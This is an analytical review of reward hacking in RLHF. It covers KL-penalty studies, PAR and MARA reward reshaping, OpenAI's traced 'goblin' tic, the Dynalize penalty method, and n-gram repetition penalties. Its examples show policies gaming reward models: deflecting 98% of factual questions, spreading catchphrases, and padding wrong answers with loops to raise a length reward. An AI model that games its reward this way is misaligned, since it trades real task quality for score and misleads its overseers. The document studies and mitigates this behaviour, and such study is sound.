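In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues showed that training a summarising policy with a weak KL penalty can make its summaries worse even as their reward rises. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL coefficient β, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with their preferences.

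An appendix contains eight summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from the reference model. The posts are on unrelated subjects, including a wish to take up gymnastics, a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, yet all eight summaries contain "???" and the phrase "negatively effecting", and five end in "pls halp". They still convey the rough gist of each post. No summary repeats a three-word sequence, so counting repeated trigrams within each summary would not have flagged any of them.

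Unlike the phrase in the worked example, these phrases are very improbable under the reference model. If the summaries had kept to the task's limit of 48 tokens, a KL divergence of 250 nats would mean that the average token had become more than a hundred times more likely. Anyone monitoring the KL divergence would have seen this, and a larger β would have prevented it. A natural-sounding phrase can come to appear in almost every output while adding only about 6 nats, which is easy to overlook among the other changes from training.

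Closeness to the reference model is also a poor guide to quality. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their trained policy, labellers preferred the one with the higher probability under the original supervised model only 47% to 48% of the time. The reward model's choice matched the labellers' 62% of the time. A KL penalty can keep a policy in the region where the reward is reliable, but it doesn't distinguish good text from bad within that region.

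Later studies traced the curve in more detail by using a second, stronger reward in place of human judgement. This "gold" reward is used only for measurement, while the policy trains on a weaker proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that the gold reward at first grows like the square root of the KL divergence, then peaks and falls. Doubling the gain early in training therefore takes four times the divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak must depend on how many human comparisons the proxy learned from, so no single KL budget suits every reward model.

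Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking reports similar declines at high KL in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which the true reward can instead improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the error relates to what optimisation favours.

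Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that the gold reward levelled off instead of falling. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against Qwen and Llama reward models, with β = 0.005, and used two much larger reward models as the gold standard. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but the gold reward fell by no more than 0.1 standard deviations from its peak.

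Average quality can hold steady while one behaviour becomes dominant. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama policy did not answer 21% of simple factual questions. After training against the Llama reward model, it did not answer 98% of them, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The researchers also deleted eight kinds of text from responses, including repeated sentences and template phrases, and re-scored the rest. Together, the eight kinds accounted for 6% to 30% of the unearned reward. Formatting and lists of resources were more prominent than repetition.

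### The case for keeping the penalty

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is suggestive and limited. In one exploratory run with β lowered to 0.001, the gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05.

The exponential formula suggests that stopping training early may have mattered as much. At β = 0.005, a reward difference of 0.05 should multiply the odds of a behaviour by about 22,000 at the optimum. The Qwen policies trained against the Llama reward model learned to deflect questions about things that don't exist. That reward model scored deflecting about half a standard deviation above inventing details, so at the optimum the policies would almost never have invented anything. They still did in 17% of tests, down from 83%. The comparison is rough because the tests were not training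 prompts, but the policies seem to have stopped well short of the optimum.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the policy's score from the reward model, but the policy won more comparisons against its starting model. Capping the reward, a cruder fix, had a similar effect.

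The KL divergence also has an advantage over other measures of distance. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximise the reward gain probability, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. The KL penalty helps prevent outputs like "pls halp" because it is infinite for actions to which the reference model gives zero probability, and very large for those to which it gives an extremely low probability.

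Developers of reasoning models often drop the KL penalty because they want the policy to move far from its starting point and write much longer chains of thought. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an open mathematics model, warns that the policy can then drift and collapse into a narrow range of outputs. For preference-trained models, the evidence favours keeping the penalty and monitoring total KL. The penalty should work best against text to which the reference model assigns very low probability, but fluent catchphrases and loops already under way need a different remedy.

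### Changing the reward scale or the optimiser

One approach limits how much reward any response can earn. Fu and colleagues replace the score r with a method they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward for training = sigmoid( r − r_ref )

Here r_ref is the score of a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. It lies between 0 and 1 and flattens out as the policy's score rises further above r_ref. It can also be averaged over several reference responses.

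A phrase bonus of 1 raises the new reward by 0.23 when a response scores the same as the reference, but by only 0.004 when the response is already 5 points ahead. There is good reason to discount high scores, because in these experiments the estimated preference tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and less closely above that.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on a general set of preference data. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rate is against the model from before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

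| Training reward | Win rate | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Training on the raw score led to a complete breakdown. Asked for slides on microchips in aerospace, the policy mixed technical terms into nonsense about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Clipping probably failed because its upper limit depends on the running mean, which rises as the policy's scores rise.

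PAR's benefit varied across models and algorithms. PPO on raw scores also collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and to 0.62 with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, the raw score ended slightly ahead, with a win rate of 0.84 compared with 0.81 for PAR. Fu and colleagues believe PAR mainly helps by stabilising PPO's reward-predicting network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which may undo some of PAR's compression because it cancels the scale of the rewards.

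They concede that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mostly lengthens the period in which a developer can safely stop training. They also did not measure repetition. In the worked example with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.23 would raise the phrase from 0.1% to about 1%, instead of 96%. But a bounded reward still needs a meaningful KL penalty, because at β = 0.005, which they used for most of the main comparison, even a bonus of 0.23 would make the phrase nearly universal at the optimum.

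GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, changes the optimum by adjusting the reward. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum if the one that is rarer under the reference model has a reward higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. MARA adds roughly that amount to the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely writes. In their tests, it increased variety without lowering quality. It could suppress a catchphrase only if responses without the phrase still score high enough to count as good.

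*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, an independent researcher's blog post, changes the optimiser rather than the reward. Its premise is that good writing depends on many choices at once, so a single token that sharply raises the reward is probably exploiting an error. At each position, the algorithm estimates the advantage of the policy's most probable token over the tokens sampled. If the advantage is modest, the update proceeds as usual. If it is disproportionately large, the algorithm makes the token less likely, with a stronger reduction when the policy already gives it a high probability.

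The test used GPT-2 small and the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". A classifier rewarded positive sentiment with up to 0.5, but any text that contained "Nietzsche" earned 1.0. Across 50 policies trained with each method, "Nietzsche" appeared in 85% of outputs from ordinary RLHF and 26% from the modified version. With the bonus removed, the two groups' sentiment scores did not differ significantly. The modified policies also stayed closer to the original model, though they took roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as long to train.

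In a variation on the experiment, the reward rose by 1 for every occurrence of the word, with no upper limit, and ordinary RLHF produced policies that wrote the word incessantly. The same mistaken preference for a word can therefore lead to one mention in most responses if the reward counts it once per response, or to a loop of endless mentions in each response if the reward counts every occurrence.

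Readers of the post fairly objected that the test suits the algorithm too well, because the flaw was a single token and the algorithm penalises single tokens. Two rewarded words, or a phrase made of common words that is rewarded only when complete, might escape the penalty. The researcher calls the results a proof of concept and suggests extending the method to n-grams. A natural next test would use a real reward model with a known favourite phrase and compare the method with simply raising β.

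## Phrases that spread across a model's responses: two traced cases

The researcher who rewarded "Nietzsche" did so deliberately, but in 2026 two teams traced recurring phrases that nobody had planted. OpenAI looked for the source of a habit that users had noticed in its released models. Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, saw phrases become common in their own training runs and tried to suppress them as they spread.

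### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases are relative, so a 175% rise could mean going from 4 answers in 10,000 to 11. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at the time.

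The habit became hard to ignore with GPT-5.4, which used the creatures as metaphors in conversations unrelated to folklore. The Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* quotes three examples from four messages of one chat, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins". Self-reinforcement may explain some of the repetition within that chat, but it doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in the first place.

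ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The Nerdy personality's prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. Per response, the ratio of its rate to everyone else's is

(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

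OpenAI argued that an internet fashion would have spread more evenly. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary. Both explanations could be true, because a reward can only amplify words that the policy already samples. The prompt alone could also account for much of the clustering, since a model told to be playful will probably use odder metaphors even if no reward has favoured them.

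To check the rewards, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare reinforcement-learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

If there were no preference either way, about half of the datasets should lean towards the creatures. OpenAI reports that 76.2% did but doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 leaning that way. If the datasets are independent, a lean at least that strong would arise by chance about once in 75 tries, so the preference is probably real. However, a count of datasets shows only the direction of the preference, and how far a phrase spreads depends on how large its bonus is relative to β. Part of the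 bonus may also have been for playfulness, which the reward was meant to encourage, because a response with a goblin in it is likely to be playful in other ways.

### How the habit reached other personalities

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of creatures also became more common without the prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that the rates with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion.

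This could happen if training raised a rare token's raw score by the same amount in every context. A language model exponentiates these scores to get probabilities, so adding c to a rare token's score multiplies its probability by about e^c. If c is 2.3, a word might go from 0.1% to 1% of responses with the prompt and from 0.001% to 0.01% without it. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so it has to be trained to confine a habit to one of them. Here there was little pressure to do so, since the KL penalty for such a rare word would be tiny.

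The figures for released models are much less uniform. In OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, "goblin" mentions rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default personality, and fell with Efficient and Professional. This chart compares two finished models, while the proportional growth was measured within training, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the order of the personalities suggests that the habit transferred mainly to styles resembling Nerdy, or that the businesslike prompts suppressed it.

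OpenAI thinks that reused training data spread the habit further. In its account, the reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention a creature. Training makes such responses more common. Developers then use some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model also learns to mention creatures by imitation, and the next round of reinforcement learning starts with a model that mentions them more often.

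A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Each link in this loop is plausible, and OpenAI has evidence for several of them: the reward scored creature words higher, their use grew during training, and they appeared in later data. But OpenAI doesn't report a controlled test of the loop. "Many examples" could still be a small fraction of the data, and imitating them might have had little effect. GPT-5.5 used more creature words than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which fits the idea that the model learned the habit from data. However, its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have acted on it directly. Separating the two explanations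 would take four training runs, one for each combination of with or without the reward and with or without the creature examples. A small model would probably be enough.

### The fixes, and the models that followed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop is not evidence that the model changed, because if two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy responses, withdrawing the prompt would remove most of them without any change to the weights.

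For future training, OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. If the filter works on words alone, it also discards examples in which the animal belongs, as the frog case shows.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tried the model in Codex, so OpenAI added a line to the tool's standing instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the line, which bans mentioning six listed creatures, or any others, unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references back. The tendency remained in the model's weights, and other software built on the model did not have the instruction. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins*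 describes chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day.

Outsiders had mixed success in reproducing the habit. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, plotted creature words in the GPT models' responses from its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before OpenAI explained the cause, quotes Arena's confirmation that the habit was real. The post's own experiments gave less clear results. When asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.4 three times, but GPT-5.5 never did. In another test, five GPT models each answered a question about fantasy and adventure ten times. Two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The writer took the results as evidence that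 the habit was not an artefact of training.

Ten answers per model to each question are too few to support that conclusion. A model that mentions goblins in 5% of its answers would give ten answers without mentioning them about 60% of the time. The questions were also poorly suited to detecting the habit, which was to use goblins as metaphors when discussing something else. A better test would sample answers to thousands of ordinary requests about software, contracts and cooking.

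The evidence for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, consists of impressions. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by thezvi, collects users' reactions, and those about the model's writing are mostly favourable. An OpenAI employee quoted there mentions a "goblinbench" without explaining it. Establishing whether the fixes worked would require counting creature words in responses from GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.1.

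### Dynalize

Baldo and colleagues could follow their phrases from the first training step. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a chat model its developer had already fully trained, and ran reinforcement learning on two tasks, counselling and story writing. They trained the counselling policy on 10,000 samples of private conversations, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. For the story policy, they used 12,414 prompts from the public LitBench collection and a reward model trained on people's choices between stories.

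Training on these reward models alone produced the "Okay" openings and the "galactic" stories. It also changed the reasoning that the story policy writes before each story. The share of these reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% by the end.

The reward model scored the story but not the reasoning before it. But the story depends on that reasoning, and an update normally applies one advantage to everything the policy wrote. Anything in the reasoning that tends to come before a high-scoring story therefore becomes more common. Naming the forum may have helped the policy write what the forum's readers like, or it may have appeared before high-scoring stories without improving them. Stock phrases in reasoning matter because developers read these traces to check what a model is doing, and a trace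 that follows a template is less informative.

The remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, the system draws 32 responses from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It labels each one as above or below the mean score for its prompt.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, acts as the proposer. It reads these responses and looks for bad habits in the higher-scoring ones, since the reward already discourages whatever the others do wrong. It describes a habit in a sentence or two and must find it under at least two prompts.
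3. A second pass throws out proposals that overlap with existing penalties. At most one new penalty then joins the active list, called the buffer.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, acts as the judge. It reads every training response and decides which penalties apply.
5. Each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. If no sampled response triggers a penalty in a given step, it leaves the buffer, though the proposer can bring it back later.

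With h_j equal to 1 if penalty j applies and 0 if it doesn't, the reward at step t is

R_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − 0.5 · Σ h_j(x, y), summed over the penalties in the buffer at step t.

Half a point is a substantial deduction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.5 higher than another has a 62% chance of being preferred, so a habit must raise the reward by more than 0.5 to remain worthwhile.

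This partly compensates for the inability of rewards that score one response at a time to detect repetition across responses. Like the reward model, the judge sees only a single reply and the conversation before it. But the proposer reads responses to 16 different prompts together and turns what they have in common into a rule that the judge can apply to each one. The rule doesn't account for how often a phrase appears. It deducts 0.5 whether an opening appears in 1% of replies or 60%, so it pushes the model towards never using the opening rather than using it in moderation.

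Dynalize also has to find a phrase after it has become noticeable and before it is universal. If a habit is present in 1% of responses, the chance that a draw of 32 contains it under two prompts is about 4%, compared with 84% if it is present in 10%. Once all 16 responses to a prompt share the habit, the deduction cancels out within the group, just as a shared bonus does. In the counselling run, "Okay" spread just as it had without Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it. A penalty on filler openings such as "Nice." and "Okay, so" entered the buffer at step 47, about a quarter of the way through the run.

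### What the penalties achieved

The proposer added 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in story writing. Few concern a particular word. In counselling, the targets include several questions stacked in one reply, menus of options for the patient, and dashes between nearly every clause. In story writing, they include villains won over by one short speech, a line from the prompt used as a refrain, and, in long stories, successive confrontations that repeat the same beat. Rep-n might detect the refrain, but it would miss the repeated confrontations if each one used new words.

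At the end of training on the reward model alone, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the listed habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average reply showed fewer than two. The most common habits persisted at low rates, while some of the rarer ones disappeared within a few steps of entering the buffer.

The next table compares reward and quality. MindEval, the counselling benchmark, rates conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. The late figures are averages over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200:

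| Training | Late reward-model score | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the policy with the lower reward did better on the benchmark. Dynalize's late scores were also higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone, so stopping that training at its best point would still have produced a weaker policy.

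MindEval averages five ratings, one of which covers natural wording and the absence of repeated phrases and templates. Without penalties, this rating fell from 3.29 at the policy's peak to 2.52 late in training, which accounts for about half of the overall decline. The ratings for clinical accuracy and professional conduct also fell. The wording rating also accounts for about half of Dynalize's final lead.

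GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the benchmarks, so Dynalize may have trained the policy to suit its judge. Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score the same counselling conversations. Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2, which largely answers this concern. Language models might still all rate highly some responses that patients and clinicians would not. A language model also played the patients, and the main counselling comparison uses one training run of each kind. Ratings by practising counsellors would be a stronger test.

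The judge adds computation because it has to read all 512 responses at every step. The proposer is larger but runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it. Dynalize also can't prevent a habit from starting, since it needs to find examples first. Baldo and colleagues have tried it only on one task at a time, with fairly similar prompts.

Judging by the published list, the check for overlapping penalties also misses some overlaps. Five of the 20 counselling penalties punish some version of explaining why a technique works, so a reply that describes how slow breathing calms the nervous system could lose 0.5 several times for one habit. Some patients would want that explanation. Many of the other penalties mention excess length, so together they push the policy towards short replies. In most of the published examples, the Dynalize reply is much shorter than the one it is compared with.

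### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Two simpler remedies might have made Dynalize unnecessary. One is to train on whole conversations, so that the reward model can detect when a counsellor keeps starting replies with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues had DeepSeek 4.1 Flash play the patient while the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward for the whole conversation.

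The policy still hacked the reward. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, much as before. Dynalize kept the benchmark score high and found some of the same habits, including stacked questions and questions that offer a choice of answers. Showing the reward model a repeated opening evidently isn't enough if it hasn't learned to penalize repetition. Four replies to one patient also don't show what the policy writes to other patients.

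Dynalize also had a gap in this setting because it applied each distinct penalty only once per conversation. A policy that used a filler opening in all four replies was penalized no more than one that used it once.

The other remedy is to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new training pairs from responses collected during training. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original roughly 30,000 samples, trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning again. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward climbed.

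They say the habits Dynalize found in this run are mostly different from the earlier ones, and conclude that a policy is likely to find new ways to exploit a corrected reward model. Some of the habits do look new. For example, one penalty targets curt sign-offs such as "Night.", which no penalty in the first run covered. Many of the original penalties concerned length, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to score shorter responses higher.

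But at least six of the 15 new penalties closely match old ones. Two cover multi-part questions (one under the same title as before), two cover restating the patient's words before asking something, one covers explaining the clinical rationale, and one covers offering a menu of answers. The retraining thus seems to have opened up some new exploits without reliably removing the ones it targeted. Neither problem showed up in the reward model's test accuracy, which was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after.

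This remedy was also weaker than the one Pang and colleagues recommended for loops, which was to keep collecting human ratings of the policy's latest outputs. Here a language model and the old reward model chose the preferred responses, and the retraining happened only once. The new pairs therefore preserved the old reward model's preferences wherever the penalties didn't apply. The experiment is good evidence that a single automatic correction isn't enough. Continual human feedback might work better, but it would cost much more.

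### Comparing the evidence

OpenAI compared outputs for the same task to measure whether its reward scored those with the creature words higher, but it reported no training run without that reward. Baldo and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalties, but they only inferred from the way "Okay" spread that the reward model favoured it, and didn't publish the score difference between replies with and without it. The opening could instead have spread because it tended to begin the longer, more elaborate replies that the reward model scored highly. Scoring a few hundred replies with the opening deleted would be enough to settle this.

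Neither investigation isolates the harm done by one phrase. The benchmark declines in the Dynalize experiments reflect all the habits together, and the "Okay" openings may have contributed very little. OpenAI points out that the goblins never produced a visible drop in an evaluation score, and people noticed them by reading. Both cases began with habits that are easy to count once someone thinks to look, but other habits may spread the same way without any single word to count. A proposer that reads responses can describe some of those, such as the stacked questions, but it sees only 32 responses at a time, so it would rarely catch anything as uncommon as the early goblins.

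Whether a recurring phrase is a fault depends partly on what the reader asked for. People who chose the Nerdy personality had asked for playful language. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it they liked the goblins, which then appeared in every other turn. The same goblin metaphor is clutter for someone who kept the default personality and wanted to know what an insurance policy excludes. "Galactic" is a clearer fault, because people who supply a story prompt want a story about that prompt, and a theme that appears regardless of the prompt displaces some of what they asked for. "Okay" is closer to a matter of style, because human counsellors say it too and the complaint is only about how often the model uses it.

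For cases like "Okay", human usage is the natural standard, but it can shift. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) links the overuse of "delve" and "meticulous" to human feedback, and cites evidence that both words abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. If people pick up words that a model overuses, the gap between its usage and theirs will narrow even if the model hasn't changed, so a baseline for measuring overuse should come from text written before the model was released.

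## N-gram penalties in the training reward

A program can detect a loop from a single response, so it can penalise the loop by subtracting a penalty for repeated n-grams from the reward. Several teams training reasoning models have used such a penalty since 2025, usually to correct problems caused by another part of the reward that depends on length.

### How a length reward leads to loops

Yeo and colleagues started with the simplest reward for mathematics, which gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had learned to write long chains of thought by imitating a stronger model. The chains grew during training until many no longer fit in the 16,000-token window. A response that reaches the limit has no final answer to check, so accuracy fell, eventually to almost zero.

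They then made the reward depend on length through a cosine curve. For a response of L tokens, with a limit of L_max, the reward is

R(L) = r_L + ½ · (r_0 − r_L) · [ 1 + cos(π · L / L_max) ]

where r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L the reward at the limit. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix swaps these two values. This version follows the paper's description.) For correct answers the reward falls from 2 to 1 as length grows, which favours brevity. For wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0, on the theory that a policy that is failing should think for longer. A response that hits the limit gets −10.

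With a limit of 14,336 tokens, the formula gives these rewards:

| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |

Lengthening a wrong answer from the first length to the last raises its reward by 7.1 points, while lengthening a correct one lowers its reward by only 0.7. The formula uses the number of tokens, whatever they contain, so padding affects the reward as much as reasoning of the same length. If padding doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, it raises the average reward on every problem that the policy solves less than about 91% of the time.

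The cosine reward stabilised length and accuracy for a while, but the policy then began to pad its answers to hard problems with repetition. Yeo and colleagues observed that the upward pressure on length was greatest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the reward's arithmetic, and that training then needed a stronger repetition penalty. They suggested adjusting the penalty during training but did not try it.

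In another run, which already had a repetition penalty, they favored long correct answers over short ones, with a reward that rose from 0 at length zero to 10 at the length limit. Answers grew much longer, and the policy became worse at finishing within the window. A repetition penalty discourages one way of lengthening answers, but it doesn't remove the reward for length.

### The penalty, token by token

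Yeo and colleagues' n-gram penalty produces a list of numbers, one for each token in the response. The program works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty set of n-grams already seen, and a penalty of zero for every token.
2. It places a window of N tokens at the start of the response and reads the n-gram inside.
3. If that n-gram is already in the set, the program gives every token in the window a penalty of P.
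4. It adds the n-gram to the set, moves the window forward by one token and repeats the check until the window reaches the end.

If a model writes "the cat sat" three times, with N = 3 and P = −0.05, the first three windows are "the cat sat", "cat sat the" and "sat the cat", which are all new. The fourth window repeats "the cat sat", so tokens 4 to 6 receive the penalty. The fifth, sixth and seventh windows are also repeats, which extends the penalty to token 9. Six tokens receive a penalty of −0.05 each, for a total of −0.30.

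The program sets each token's penalty to P instead of adding P for every repeated window that contains the token. Token 6 lies in three repeated windows, but its reward falls by 0.05 rather than 0.15. If the penalties accumulated, the total would be −0.60, and the penalty for long loops would be nearly N times as large.

The actual runs used N = 40 with the same P, so the nine-token example is too short to receive a penalty. A repeated phrase can still be penalized if it is shorter than 40 tokens. If "the cat sat" repeats for 43 tokens, the 40-token window starting at token 4 matches the one starting at token 1, and all 40 tokens in the later window receive the penalty. In general, a loop of a k-token phrase triggers the penalty once it has run for k + 40 tokens, and the penalty then covers every token after the first copy of the phrase.

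### Assigning blame with a discount

Listing penalties by token lets the training algorithm distinguish the loop from the reasoning before it. Yeo and colleagues trained with PPO, which gives each token its own advantage based on the rewards that follow it. They changed the formula so that correctness and repetition could have different discount factors:

A(t) = Σ [ γ_c^k · r_c(t+k) + γ_p^k · r_p(t+k) ] − V(t), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

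Here r_c is the cosine reward, which is given only at the last token; r_p is the repetition penalty for each token; and V(t) is the future reward that PPO's additional network predicts. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a response ends with 400 penalised tokens. This table shows how much of the penalty counts against tokens at different positions, before PPO subtracts its prediction:

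| Position of the token | γ_p = 1 | γ_p = 0.999 | γ_p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens before the loop | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.03 |
| First penalised token | 20.0 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| 50 tokens from the end | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Without discounting, a correct algebra step 500 tokens before the loop receives the full penalty of 20, which is ten times the maximum reward for a correct answer. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the penalty on that step to almost zero.

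The correctness reward, unlike the repetition penalty, needs a discount factor (γ_c) very close to 1. At γ_c = 0.99, a reward at the end of the response shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its value 1,000 tokens earlier, so the early steps that made the answer possible get almost no credit. In the runs with low γ_c, the policy abandoned any approach that didn't produce an answer quickly and used "alternatively" more often. The word had become rarer when the policy was padding with repetition, so its frequency is not a reliable sign of reasoning quality.

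These are the accuracies, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B on two mathematics tests, a science test and a general-knowledge test:

| γ_c | γ_p | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
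| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward clearly does harm, but the evidence for discounting the penalty is weaker. On MATH-500, discounts of 0.99 and 0.999 both score about two points higher than no discount, but 0.99 scores lower than no discount on the other three tests. A discount of 0.999 scores best on every test except AIME, where it trails by 0.4 points, or about two responses out of 480. Yeo and colleagues nonetheless used 0.99 in most of their other experiments.

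A value of 0.999 may have done better than 0.99 on all four tests because it raises the limit on the penalty that counts against any one token. At 0.99, that limit is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, however long the loop. Padding a wrong answer from 3,584 tokens to 10,752 raises the reward by 7.1, so at the first token of such a loop the gain is still larger than the penalty. The remaining penalty outweighs the remaining gain only from about 5,800 tokens onwards, so training has to discourage the loop from the middle. At 0.999 the limit is 50, and the penalty outweighs the gain from the first token of the loop.

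A strong discount may also miss the point where the problem began. Duan and colleagues' detector often predicted loops more than 1,300 tokens ahead, and with a discount factor of 0.99, tokens that far from the loop receive almost none of the penalty. This may be appropriate, since no particular token causes the model to get stuck on a hard problem, but the penalty then mostly teaches the policy to leave a loop or not to enter one, not how to avoid getting stuck.

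Yeo and colleagues also say that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than a single deduction for the whole response, but they give no figures for that comparison.

### Other formulas for the same idea

GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, so teams that use it tend to score repetition with a single number per response, which they compute in different ways.

In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) subtracted a penalty from the reward equal to the share of a response's tokens that lie in repeated trigrams, multiplied by a weight of 1.0. A response consisting of "the cat sat" three times would receive a penalty of 0.67 if only the later copies count, or 1.0 if the first copy counts as well.

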